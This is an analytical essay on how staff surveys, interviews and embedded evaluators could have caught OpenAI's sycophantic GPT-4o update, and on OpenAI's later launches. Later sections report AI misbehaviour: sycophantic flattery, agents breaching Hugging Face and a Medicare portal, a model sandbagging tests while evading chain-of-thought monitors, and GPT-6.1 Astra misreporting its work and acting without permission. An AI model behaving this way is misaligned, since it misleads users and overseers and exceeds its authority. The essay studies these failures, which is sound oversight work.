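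The question about untested faults would probably have given the clearest warning. Staff who had discussed sycophancy and researchers studying emotional reliance could both have named sycophancy in their answers. A manager could then have checked the list of launch tests and found none for it. Staff would have named other faults too, so the survey could not have shown that sycophancy would cause trouble next. But checking each fault that several people named would have taken little work.

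The question about mixed evidence comes closest to the decision OpenAI later had to make, but the answers would have depended on its wording. OpenAI wrote in May that it had always valued interactive testing in its red teaming and high-level safety checks, so staff thinking of cyberattacks or biological weapons could have answered a general question about expert judgement favourably. Only a question about the model's personality would have covered the neglected area.

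Even then, the testers might have answered yes. OpenAI designed expert testing to catch problems that its metrics missed, and if it had never overruled the testers because of a good A/B result, they would have had no reason to expect it to. Nobody has reported how OpenAI treated their earlier doubts. The testers would more likely have answered no, because no public account describes OpenAI holding back a launch over such doubts, but this is thin evidence.

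The question about the last concern has the same difficulty, and the answers would also depend on which staff were surveyed. If the staff warnings about preference signals came before April 2025, the people who gave them might have reported that the warnings had no effect. But those people may have worked on training rather than testing, in which case a survey of only the testers would have missed them.

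Favourable answers about growth would have meant little. An employee who shares OpenAI's view of return visits will not feel pressured by a usage target, and the goal can affect decisions most strongly when people no longer see it as competing with anything else. The nuclear results also suggest modest expectations, since statements about safety and production goals correlated significantly with performance in only seven of 22 comparisons. If many testers had said that targets made it harder to argue for a delay, that would have been worth investigating, but a lack of such complaints would not have shown that the targets had no effect.

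If asked who had authority over the launch, testers would probably have named different people, or no one, because OpenAI reviewed model behaviour less formally than severe risks. Their answers would have shown a weakness that affected every launch, much like the lack of a rule on mixed evidence.

Of the six questions, only the one about the last release might have shown a problem with GG. If testers had regretted that update, managers would have learned that their baseline for judging HH was already faulty. If nobody had noticed a problem, the survey would have repeated the company's mistake.

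### A survey takes longer than a release

All of this assumes somebody had run the survey in time. The nuclear survey was open for eight weeks, from 14 June to 11 August 2010. OpenAI released HH about four weeks after GG, so a survey of that length started on the day GG came out would still have been open when HH reached every user.

A yearly or quarterly survey can therefore show the conditions in which a company makes launch decisions, but little about any one launch. To be useful for HH, a survey would have had to run in January or February, and managers would have had to act on it before the update was ready.

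A much shorter poll could be part of the launch process. Before each release, every expert tester could answer anonymously whether they would release the model that day, delay it for a week or abandon it. With a few dozen testers or fewer, this would take an hour. A result such as "nine of 15 testers would wait a week" would still have been a judgement, but decision-makers would have found it harder to treat the testers' doubts as a vague feeling.

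A poll like this would be part of the launch process as well as an indicator, so managers would soon learn to anticipate it. Testers might also vote differently once they knew their answers could delay a colleague's work. A company would have to keep the votes secret from the model's developers.

### How a small team disappears in an average

Even good survey questions can give misleading results if the company reports only one figure for all staff. The following example is hypothetical because OpenAI has not disclosed how many people tested HH.

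Suppose a company has 600 employees, of whom 15 are expert testers. The survey asks whether the company would delay a launch based on the testers' judgement when the metrics look good.

| Group | Favourable answers | People | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert testers | 3 | 15 | 20% |
| Everyone else | 468 | 585 | 80% |
| Whole company | 471 | 600 | 78.5% |

The overall score is a healthy-looking 78.5% even though four out of five testers, the people with direct experience of the matter, answered unfavourably. The 15 testers are only 2.5% of the staff, so their answers barely affect the total. It would have been 80.5% if all of them had answered favourably and 78% if none had.

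The company-wide score can hide trends in the same way. If 12 of the 15 testers had answered favourably a year earlier, and everybody else had answered as they do now, the company's score that year would have been 80%. The share of testers answering favourably would since have fallen from 80% to 20%, but the company's score would have fallen by only 1.5 points.

The testers' result is worth taking seriously even though there were only 15 of them. If each had the same 80% chance of answering favourably as their colleagues, the chance of three or fewer favourable answers would be about one in a million. Ten favourable answers instead of the expected 12 would have been much weaker evidence of a difference.

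Research on software teams gives another reason to look at teams separately. In *Psychological Safety in Software Engineering Teams*, Manzoor, Akbar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies of psychological safety, the shared belief that people can ask questions, admit mistakes and challenge existing practices without suffering for it. They found that psychological safety is a property of teams, influenced by leadership, workload and other factors. A company can have both open and fearful teams, so a company-wide average may not describe either kind.

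An assessor should also separate managers' answers from those of the people they manage. *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture* reports that managers almost always see the safety culture more favourably than the people doing the work, though the size of the gap varies. So if OpenAI's launch managers had been more confident than its testers, that alone would have been unremarkable, but a gap of 60 points, as in the example, would have stood out.

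### What reporting by team costs

People answer candidly partly because they believe nobody can trace their answers to them. Reporting results by team weakens that protection. If all 15 testers give an unfavourable answer, their manager knows what each of them said. If the company also breaks the results down by seniority, a team's only senior member has no anonymity.

The usual remedy is to publish nothing for groups below a minimum size, often by merging them into a larger department. This removes the result that matters most and may still not protect the testers. In the example, if the company withheld the testers' figure but published 78.5% for all 600 people and 80% for the other 585, a manager could calculate that those groups gave 471 and 468 favourable answers, so three testers had answered favourably. If the company rounded the figures to 79% and 80%, the manager could work out only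 that between one and ten had.

Another method protects respondents by randomizing some of their answers. Each person privately tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, a second toss decides the answer. Nobody can then tell whether an individual's answer is real, but the company can still estimate the true share because it knows the odds of a random answer. For a survey of 600 people, the estimate would typically be wrong by less than four percentage points. For a group of 15 testers, whose members need the protection more, it would be wrong by about 22 points, which is too imprecise to be much use.

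A better compromise is to limit who sees the team's result instead of making it less precise. An outside assessor could collect the answers and tell the board's safety committee only whether the testers' result had crossed a threshold that the company set in advance. The assessor could also combine the testers with other staff whose job is to look for faults, such as red teamers and safety evaluators. The combined group of perhaps 40 or 50 would offer some protection and still be distinct from the rest of the company. But red teamers work on risks for which OpenAI already had formal checks, so their more favourable answers could dilute the testers' result.

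Answers to the free-text question about untested faults give the most specific warning because people write down what worries them, but in a small team colleagues may recognise the writer. The assessor could pass on only a list of the faults that two or more people named, without their wording.

### Surveys at AI developers

Without OpenAI's own survey data, the closest evidence from AI companies is indirect and doesn't answer the questions above. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives credit for an xAI survey that collects only forecasts. The Future of Life Institute's questions about whistleblowing cover a company's rules, which may differ from what its testers experience.

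The Times interviews are much closer to staff experience, but they were not a survey. They can show that some employees had doubts about HH, but not how widely their colleagues shared those doubts.

OpenAI's managers could have surveyed the testers at any time, and an outside auditor could have done so with the company's permission. The public could have learned the results only if OpenAI published them or somebody leaked them, which makes surveys one of the least accessible indicators for outsiders.

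The Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) changes this only slightly. It requires companies that sign it to track the processes and measures they use to manage systemic risk, so that they can show the EU's AI Office how they comply if it asks. A company that relied on a staff survey as evidence of a healthy risk culture might therefore have to show the survey to the Office. The Code does not require the company to publish the results or to include any particular question in the survey.

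Companies have an incentive to ask questions that get favourable answers. At the US nuclear sites, answers to the 60 statements averaged a favourable 5.61 out of 7, and the statements about personal responsibility scored higher. A company could truthfully report that most of its staff are comfortable raising concerns, even if it had not learned what happens to those concerns. Before relying on such a figure, the AI Office would need at least the wording of the question, the response rate and the result for the teams that test models.

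## What interviews and observation would have found

A survey might have shown that OpenAI's testers expected good metrics to outweigh their doubts, but it could not have explained why. An interviewer could have asked the testers what happened the last time they objected, then asked the person who made the decision the same question.

### Reconstructing a decision

In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer works from a fixed list of topics but can ask for examples and follow up on unexpected answers. Because every interview covers the same topics, an assessor can compare people's accounts.

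To learn how a company decides on launches, the interviewer can pick one recent release and ask each participant separately when they first used the model, what they thought of it, whom they told, what reply they got, and when they learned that it would launch. Questions about opinions come last because people tend to describe their company's habits as they would like them to be, which is harder to do when recounting the events of a particular week.

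Interviews are often most useful where the accounts disagree. Suppose a tester remembers warning a manager about flattery, and the manager remembers a remark about tone. Both may be honest, and the assessor has found where the warning lost its content. The public accounts of HH cannot settle whether testers kept the word "sycophancy" to themselves or decision-makers heard it and went ahead, but a dozen such interviews probably could have.

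An assessor who sits in on a launch review can notice things that participants no longer do, such as who attends, which evidence is presented first, whether anybody answers an objection and who speaks last. People behave better when a stranger is in the room, so one meeting is weak evidence and the assessor would want to attend several.

### How regulators use these methods

De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, began to supervise behaviour and culture at banks and insurers after the financial crisis of 2008, and hired organisational psychologists to do it. Its examiners read board papers, send questionnaires, interview directors and senior managers, and sit in on board meetings. They ask how the board reached particular decisions and who disagreed, then watch whether directors disagree in practice. One pattern they look for is a dominant chief executive whose colleagues have stopped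 objecting, which would appear in the minutes as unanimous agreement.

The bank discusses its findings with the firm and can press for changes, but confidentiality rules generally prevent it from publishing results for a named firm. Outsiders therefore cannot check how often its warnings came before trouble.

The NRC stations resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant in the United States, where they attend meetings and talk to staff. If a plant's performance deteriorates badly, the NRC sends a larger team to assess safety culture through interviews, focus groups and observation. The team asks operators, maintenance workers, engineers and managers whether they would raise a concern and how managers responded to earlier ones.

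At Davis-Besse, the Ohio nuclear plant where a leak caused a cavity in the reactor vessel head, the owner's investigation found that managers had concentrated on production and done the minimum needed to satisfy the regulator. Staff had seen signs of the leak well before anyone found the cavity. But the investigators already knew about the cavity, so their finding about managers is weak evidence that interviews would have given an earlier warning. Lloyd's Register's visit to the Deepwater Horizon is better evidence, because its interviewers learned before the blowout that the crew felt they had little influence ashore.

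### Whom to interview at OpenAI

An assessor arriving in early April 2025 would have found OpenAI preparing HH. The obvious launch to reconstruct would have been GG, because it was released in late March and staff would still have remembered it well. The table lists the people the assessor would have needed to reach and a question for each.

| Role | What they might have known | Question |
|---|---|---|
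| Model designers who did the vibe checks | What felt wrong about GG or earlier versions | What did you last dislike about a model, and whom did you tell? |
| Engineers who chose the reward signals | Staff warnings about relying on user preferences, if colleagues had given them by then | Which training signal worries you most? |
| Evaluation researchers | Sycophancy tests were in development | Which test are you building that launches do not yet use, and why not? |
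| Researchers on emotional reliance | The heaviest users had the worst outcomes | Has anybody used your results in a launch decision? |
| Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT | How much return visits counted | What would make you hold back a version that users prefer? |
| Executives who received the March emails | Users were having strange and intense conversations | What have users told you lately that surprised you, and who is looking into it? |
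| Whoever approved launches | How the company settled mixed evidence | When did an expert objection last stop a launch? |

The assessor should put the last question to everybody, because the answer is easy to misread. An answer of "never" could mean that managers had overruled every objection or that testers had never objected. In the second case, OpenAI had no experience of a conflict between testers and metrics, and the assessor would have to ask what people expected to happen if one arose. If an executive named a launch that an objection had stopped, the assessor could check the story with the testers. If testers and executives named different launches, or each assumed that the other group had the final say, that would also count against OpenAI.

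The evaluation researchers would probably have given the clearest warning. OpenAI later confirmed that its research on mirroring and emotional reliance had not become part of the deployment process, so an honest researcher could have told an interviewer this in early April. A process record would also have shown the gap, but an interviewer could have learned the reason for it. A researcher might have said that a test was two weeks from completion, which calls for a short delay, or that nobody on the product side had asked for one, which suggests a deeper problem.

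The assessor would also have been one of the few people to hear from both executives and model designers in the same week. An executive might have mentioned the emails, and a model designer might have complained that GG agreed with everything. Neither remark would have been alarming by itself, and nothing on record shows that anyone at OpenAI connected the two before HH. The number of departments an assessor reaches may therefore matter more than the number of interviews.

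Interviewing only senior people would probably have given the assessor false reassurance. OpenAI says its vibe checks involve "trusting how the model feels in real use", and an executive could have repeated that sincerely three weeks before the company launched HH against its testers' instincts.

### What earlier decisions could have revealed

OpenAI counted five major GPT-4o updates by May 2025, and expert testers had tried each model before its release. If that total includes HH, an assessor could have asked about four earlier launches. Four are too few to estimate how often testers disagreed with the metrics, but enough to show whether they ever had and how OpenAI responded.

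The November 2024 version deserved particular attention, since Cheng and colleagues later found that it validated people who were in the wrong far more often than humans did. An interviewer could have asked whether anyone had noticed this. If testers had complained, the assessor would have had an earlier override to examine. If they hadn't, they might have been getting used to flattery themselves. The Model Behavior team had spent years turning the chatbot from "a prudent robot to a warm, empathetic friend", as Hill and Valentino-DeVries put it, so its members may have been slow to object to warmth. Managers should therefore take it seriously when such a team complains that a model is too eager to please.

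OpenAI had dealt with this kind of unease before. In 2020, before ChatGPT, the app Replika used OpenAI's technology to let people create AI friends, and many users fell in love with them. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the technology with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Staff argued in memos and on Slack about whether to let Replika continue. Some thought it too risky, and others thought adults should be free to choose. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content.

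Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report that the objections caused OpenAI's split with Replika. But if an interviewer had asked when staff concerns about emotional dependence had last led OpenAI to give up a product or a customer, the best available answer might have been Replika, four years earlier.

The second episode was the launch of a more humanlike voice for ChatGPT in May 2024. Outside testers with early access thanked the chatbot more often and, when testing ended, told it "I'll miss you". The voice feature inspired OpenAI's study with MIT, and an assessor might have counted this as a good sign because the company had turned an odd observation into research. But the study's finding about heavy users, which held whether or not people used voice, does not seem to have changed how OpenAI judged HH. The interviewer would have needed to ask whether the company was willing to delay a launch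 over a soft concern as well as study it.

### Watching the launch decision

All of these interviews could have pointed to sycophancy as a neglected hazard, but only someone present when OpenAI decided to release HH could have warned about HH itself. An observer would have heard whether people treated launching as the default, as OpenAI's later account suggests they did, and seen whether the testers were in the room.

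OpenAI has not said whether it made the launch decision in a formal review, a chat thread or a conversation between two people, so there may have been no meeting to observe. An assessor could still have asked to attend the next launch review, and recorded it as a finding if nobody could say when or where it would take place.

Observation also takes longer than interviewing. Major updates came about every ten weeks, so an observer might have seen two decisions in a five-month stay, and there might have been no disagreement over either. It is more practical to interview people about past decisions first, then observe the next one with those accounts in mind.

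### What the Times interviews recovered

Hill and Valentino-DeVries came closest to carrying out such an exercise at OpenAI, but afterwards and as journalists. They interviewed about 40 people, including executives, safety engineers and researchers. OpenAI's own report described a process without names, teams or history. The interviews revealed the role return visits played, the Slack channel, which team had doubts, and the company's reasons for going back to GG.

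They also showed that staff had information the company had not collected. In June 2025 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave an internal talk on making ChatGPT safe for vulnerable users. Employees then approached him on Slack and at lunch, and some described the difficult experiences of relatives and friends. The talk prompted these conversations, but the publicity about HH may have contributed, so it is unclear how much an interviewer would have heard in March.

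The verdict that HH "felt off" matters most for judging the decision, but the article has only one witness for it, fewer than for the A/B result or the Slack channel. OpenAI's admission that testers had misgivings does support the verdict.

Despite their access, the reporters did not establish who approved the launch or whether anybody asked for a delay. They may have asked and got no answer, or may not have trusted the answers enough to print them. Interviewers without documents have to rely on people to answer the most sensitive questions candidly. An assessor with the launch record could have pressed an executive about a particular message.

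### Memory and motive after a scandal

By the time the article appeared, OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits, and hindsight could have made people remember their doubts as stronger than they were. The employees who spoke with OpenAI's approval had been working to make ChatGPT safer, which gave them a reason to say the company had learned its lessons. Those who spoke anonymously did so without the company's supervision, but people with grievances are more likely to talk to a reporter.

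These motives do not cancel out, and interviewing more people with the same motive does not help, but written evidence from the time does. When Krueger told the Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen", the memos and Slack debates of 2020 supported the remark because staff wrote them long before anyone sued. No published message from April 2025 similarly supports the testers' warning about HH.

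Statements against the speaker's interest also deserve more weight. Turley told the reporters that tracking how often people used ChatGPT had been "controversial at the time". He had wanted the measure, and had no obvious reason to invent colleagues who objected to it.

Interviews before a launch avoid most of the distortion of hindsight, but employees are more afraid to speak. The anonymous employees told the Times that they feared losing their jobs, although OpenAI bans retaliation against staff who raise concerns and has run an anonymous Integrity Line since April 2024. The policy also protects disclosures to government agencies. An assessor invited by the company is neither a regulator nor an internal channel, which leaves a gap in these protections. Before the first interview, the assessor would need a written promise that OpenAI would not try to identify who said what.

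### Who could do such interviews now

Until recently, AI companies invited outsiders mainly to test models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of the nonprofit evaluator METR, was an outside review done under narrow terms. The reviewers worked from a single internal document, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it redacted nothing.

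In September 2026 Anthropic promised evaluators a position closer to a bank examiner's. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who can talk to employees and follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys its models. They could "assess how a company operates", which is close to assessing its culture. But the work planned for Accenture consists of testing models and safeguards.

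The first team with such access came from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the arrangement on 15 October, and a Ukrainian news report (Syzov, 2026) sets out the terms. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. METR will publish its assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot block publication but can demand redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

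Those terms would suit an inquiry into a launch like HH fairly well, because a finding such as "an expert objected and nobody replied" reveals nothing about a model's architecture. After a scandal, though, a company's lawyers may be involved in much of the discussion, so the exception for privileged material could cover a great deal.

METR has also shown that interviews inside an AI company can support a published conclusion. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed staff surveys and performance data. The team was studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not its culture. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a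 broader right than the October announcement describes, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose this and identify which conclusions depended on the missing evidence.

OpenAI's arrangements are tighter. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes their terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The evaluation group Apollo Research has the most detailed rules on interviews. It cannot publish anything based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month study by six people of whether models try to subvert the controls on them.

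NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the internal Slack. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

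Under those rules, an assessor would have had trouble reporting what the Times did. The complaint about HH was in a Slack channel and came from model designers, whom OpenAI would have had no particular reason to approve for a study of subversion. If one of them had come forward anyway, OpenAI would have known about the conversation before it started. The reporters had far less access to records than an embedded assessor would have had, but they could promise anonymity and publish what they were told.

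Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the work most relevant to the April failure. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the scope and quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, including those for deception and manipulation. Reviewers doing similar work in early 2025 might well have noticed that no launch test covered sycophancy. Transluce cannot publish results on models that are still internal, as HH was until its release, but its full findings go to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which could have acted on a finding before the public heard of it.

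| Assessor and company | Agreed subject | Could it have reached a decision like the one on HH? |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | Yes, if METR chose to examine launches |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models subvert controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Unlikely |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of alignment evaluations | Partly, through a missing test |
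| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run, and monitoring | Unlikely |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | No |

None of the OpenAI assignments covers culture or launch decisions as such. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for including them, arguing that a company's procedures, controls and norms can matter as much to its risks as the model does. The paper's examples include how a company responds to worrying behaviour, and OpenAI's treatment of the March emails would have been a fair test of that.

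An assessment can widen its scope in a later phase, but getting staff to speak candidly may be harder. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for two outside evaluators who had investigated an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on the AI company Hugging Face. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, a model designer with doubts about the next release has to consider what happened to those employees before talking to an assessor.

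## What later launches show about the promised changes

An assessor with the access METR now has at Anthropic could check whether OpenAI decided on every launch since April 2025 in the way it had promised. Outsiders can make a rougher check using the launches themselves, the documents OpenAI published with them and a few leaks.

In its report of 2 May 2025, OpenAI promised several changes to its launch process. The table lists the five most relevant to HH.

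| Promise | Public evidence since | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch | OpenAI cancelled a model in September 2026 partly because of deception. No known case concerns personality | Partly kept |
| Block launches on qualitative signals even when A/B results look good | No known case either way | Unknown |
| Add an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which interested users try a model before launch | No clear sign that one took place | Unknown |
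| Make sycophancy evaluations part of the deployment process | OpenAI published scores for GPT-5 and cited internal tests for a later update | Kept, but with no published pass mark |
| Announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations | OpenAI announced later updates, but gave the details late or not at all | Partly kept |

The promise about qualitative signals matters most for HH because it would have reversed the April decision, but it is hard to check. If OpenAI held back an update because its testers disliked it, the public would probably never hear of it. If OpenAI overruled them again, the public would learn of their doubts only through a leak or another failure. OpenAI planned the alpha phase only for "some cases", so it could go a year without one without breaking its promise.

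### GPT-5 and the new sycophancy score

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, about 14 weeks after the report. Its system card, which describes the model's safety testing, included a section on sycophancy. On prompts that resembled real conversations, GPT-5's main model was far less sycophantic than the latest GPT-4o, and its slower reasoning model did better still. Early A/B tests also showed a large fall in sycophancy.

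OpenAI did not say what score would have stopped the launch, so outsiders cannot tell whether the test could have blocked it. GPT-5 did so much better than GPT-4o that the question of stopping the launch may never have come up.

The score may also not be independent of training. OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward signal for GPT-5, and if the same grader produced the published results, training had pushed the model towards a good result, much as the thumbs ratings had done for HH. The new signal at least penalised sycophancy directly, but a grader that detects only blatant flattery would train a model to avoid that and not subtler kinds of agreement.

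Outside tests provide a partial check on the promised changes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI also found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated crises. GPT-5 still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots, the problem most likely to be mistaken for success when return visits are counted.

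In the system card, OpenAI described emotional dependence as hard to measure, partly because it seemed rare. After the launch, the company analysed a sample of conversations and found signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15% of users. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people.

OpenAI also launched GPT-5 despite some bad results. The main model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on tests for threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content. It also got worse at putting OpenAI's instructions ahead of those from developers and users. OpenAI promised to follow up on these problems. Its researchers read the offending answers with sexual content and judged them low in severity.

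OpenAI released the April 2025 update because it gave good test results more weight than experts' doubts. It released GPT-5 despite a bad result, relying on experts' judgement instead. The GPT-5 decision is easy to defend if the offending answers really were mild, but it shows that a measured regression does not automatically block a release.

### The return of GPT-4o

When GPT-5 came out, OpenAI removed all its older models from ChatGPT. Surge AI, a company that evaluates models with human raters, describes an even swifter backlash from users who found GPT-4o more personable and GPT-5 stiff and robotic. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

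OpenAI had restored a model because people missed it, and by the company's own measurement that model was nearly three times as sycophantic as its replacement.

OpenAI still had reasons to bring GPT-4o back. GPT-5 remained the default, so people had to choose GPT-4o, and taking away a chatbot that someone depends on can do harm. OpenAI had seen this with Replika. When the app began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. A gradual withdrawal may have been kinder than an overnight one, although the subscribers who wanted GPT-4o back were probably the ones most exposed to its faults.

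OpenAI's promises of 2 May covered launches, so restoring an old model broke none of them. This is a gap, because restoring a model can expose the same users to the same behaviour as an update.

### Friendlier updates and the "Code Orange" memo

OpenAI then made GPT-5 itself warmer. A user copied the announcement to OpenAI's forum in a post called *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*. OpenAI called the changes subtle and said they would add "small, genuine touches" such as "Good question". It also said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy compared with GPT-5's previous personality.

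This was a clear improvement on April, when OpenAI had not proactively announced the GPT-4o update and had no sycophancy test to cite. But the announcement gave no figures, and the user who posted it complained that "Great question!" was now appearing in replies where it hadn't before.

Comparing each update with the previous version can also miss a gradual change. If a test cannot detect an increase in sycophancy smaller than 5%, ten updates could each pass and together raise sycophancy by up to about 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). OpenAI could guard against this by also comparing each update with a fixed reference, such as GPT-5's August score.

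The fullest documentation of a small update came that autumn. On 3 October 2025 OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI reported in its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and cut the responses that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. The addendum also compared the new version's safety results with those of the 15 August model. OpenAI published it on 27 October, 24 days after the update. OpenAI had begun to withdraw HH after four days, so documentation on that schedule would have come too late to help its users.

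The same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. Four people with access to OpenAI's Slack told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year.

In mid-October Altman also said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. Users would soon be able to choose a personality, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly", which partly fulfilled a promise OpenAI had made after the rollback. OpenAI also planned to allow erotic conversations for adults, ending a ban that dated from the Replika dispute.

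An assessor would count the memo against OpenAI on the first sign in Measure 8.3, the tone that leaders set. The memo set a number and a deadline for the competing goal and went to all staff, while no public account describes a company-wide target for sycophancy. Turley's message also linked the shortfall in users to the safer model, which could have encouraged staff to blame safety for the shortfall.

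The memo does not prove that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety. A company can gain 5% more users through better search, lower prices or expansion into new countries, and OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe only one of the memo's goals, and nobody has reported that OpenAI overruled its testers to meet it. To judge whether the target affected launches, an assessor would need to see what OpenAI did with the next update that users liked but testers doubted.

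### The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra

By 2026 OpenAI's most capable models were working as agents, using software and websites to carry out tasks with little supervision. Their failures that summer differed from GPT-4o's flattery. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's agents gained access to the Australian government's Medicare portal in June and that others broke into Hugging Face in July. Fortune (2026) reports that the Hugging Face breach involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed, unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated.

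OpenAI then became more cautious about its next model, GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI paused some model work. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted its own safeguards were strong enough for it to continue. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

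OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a new evaluation of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. Staff cannot use a model internally until it passes. This goes further than the promise of May 2025, which covered only releases to users. The Hugging Face breach helps to explain the change. OpenAI concluded from retrospective testing that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach, which implies that its internal safeguards were weaker.

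The same document also reports that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor through its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. OpenAI still released it because this evidence came mostly from tests that instructed the model to misbehave, while its ordinary behaviour had improved. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

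GPT-6.1 Astra was due to follow in October. On 28 September, the day before OpenAI's developer conference, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the launch. According to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, the new model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it did worse than its predecessor in two areas:

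- **Deception.** It did not always tell users honestly what it had and had not done.
- **Acting without permission.** It pressed on with tasks without asking the user, and sometimes reached for outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. She described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from being lazy, meaning giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. The training that made it more persistent may also have made it more willing to overstep, although Jain did not say this was the cause.

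The reports differ on whether the decision is final. Euronews' *OpenAI postpones release of latest AI model over security concerns* (2026) calls it a postponement, while Zeff writes that OpenAI will instead work on the safety of future models.

OpenAI's decision to scrap the release only partly reassured critics of the AI industry. In Sunil (2026), *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns*, Kate Devlin of King's College London points out that companies, not regulators, still decide what is safe. David Krueger of the University of Montreal, who favours a pause in AI development, welcomed the decision but said that nobody understands AI well enough to build it safely.

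### What changed between April 2025 and September 2026

| | HH, April 2025 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In favour of launch | Good offline evaluations, A/B results and return visits | Better writing, more persistence, less need for help |
| Against launch | Some testers felt that it was off | Poor results on alignment tests, and concerns from researchers |
| Was there a test for the fault? | No | Yes |
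| Expected size of the change | Fairly subtle | OpenAI's next leading model |
| Likely harm | Flattery, bad advice and emotional reliance | Unauthorised actions and false reports about them |
| Recent warnings | Private emails and the company's own study | Two publicised security incidents |
| Decision | Launched, then withdrawn | Cancelled before launch |

The September decision shows progress in how OpenAI handles deception. In May 2025 OpenAI used its deception tests mostly to track progress, and they did not directly block launches. Sixteen months later a bad result on deception helped stop a launch, even though the model was more capable than its predecessor. This is close to the rule that a candidate should not launch if it is worse than the version it replaces.

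The September case is weaker evidence about how OpenAI treats testers' concerns, because it does not show that expert unease alone would now stop a launch. In April the measurements supported release and only the testers' unease counted against it, whereas in September the alignment measurements were a reason not to release. Even a company that ignored every unquantified doubt would have had numbers to act on.

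The order of events inside OpenAI might be more informative. Zeff writes that researchers raised the concerns during internal testing. Their unease had independent influence if they noticed something odd while using the model and OpenAI then delayed the launch to investigate, but not if the automated tests failed first and the researchers then explained why. Neither Zeff's reporting nor Jain's published remarks establish which happened.

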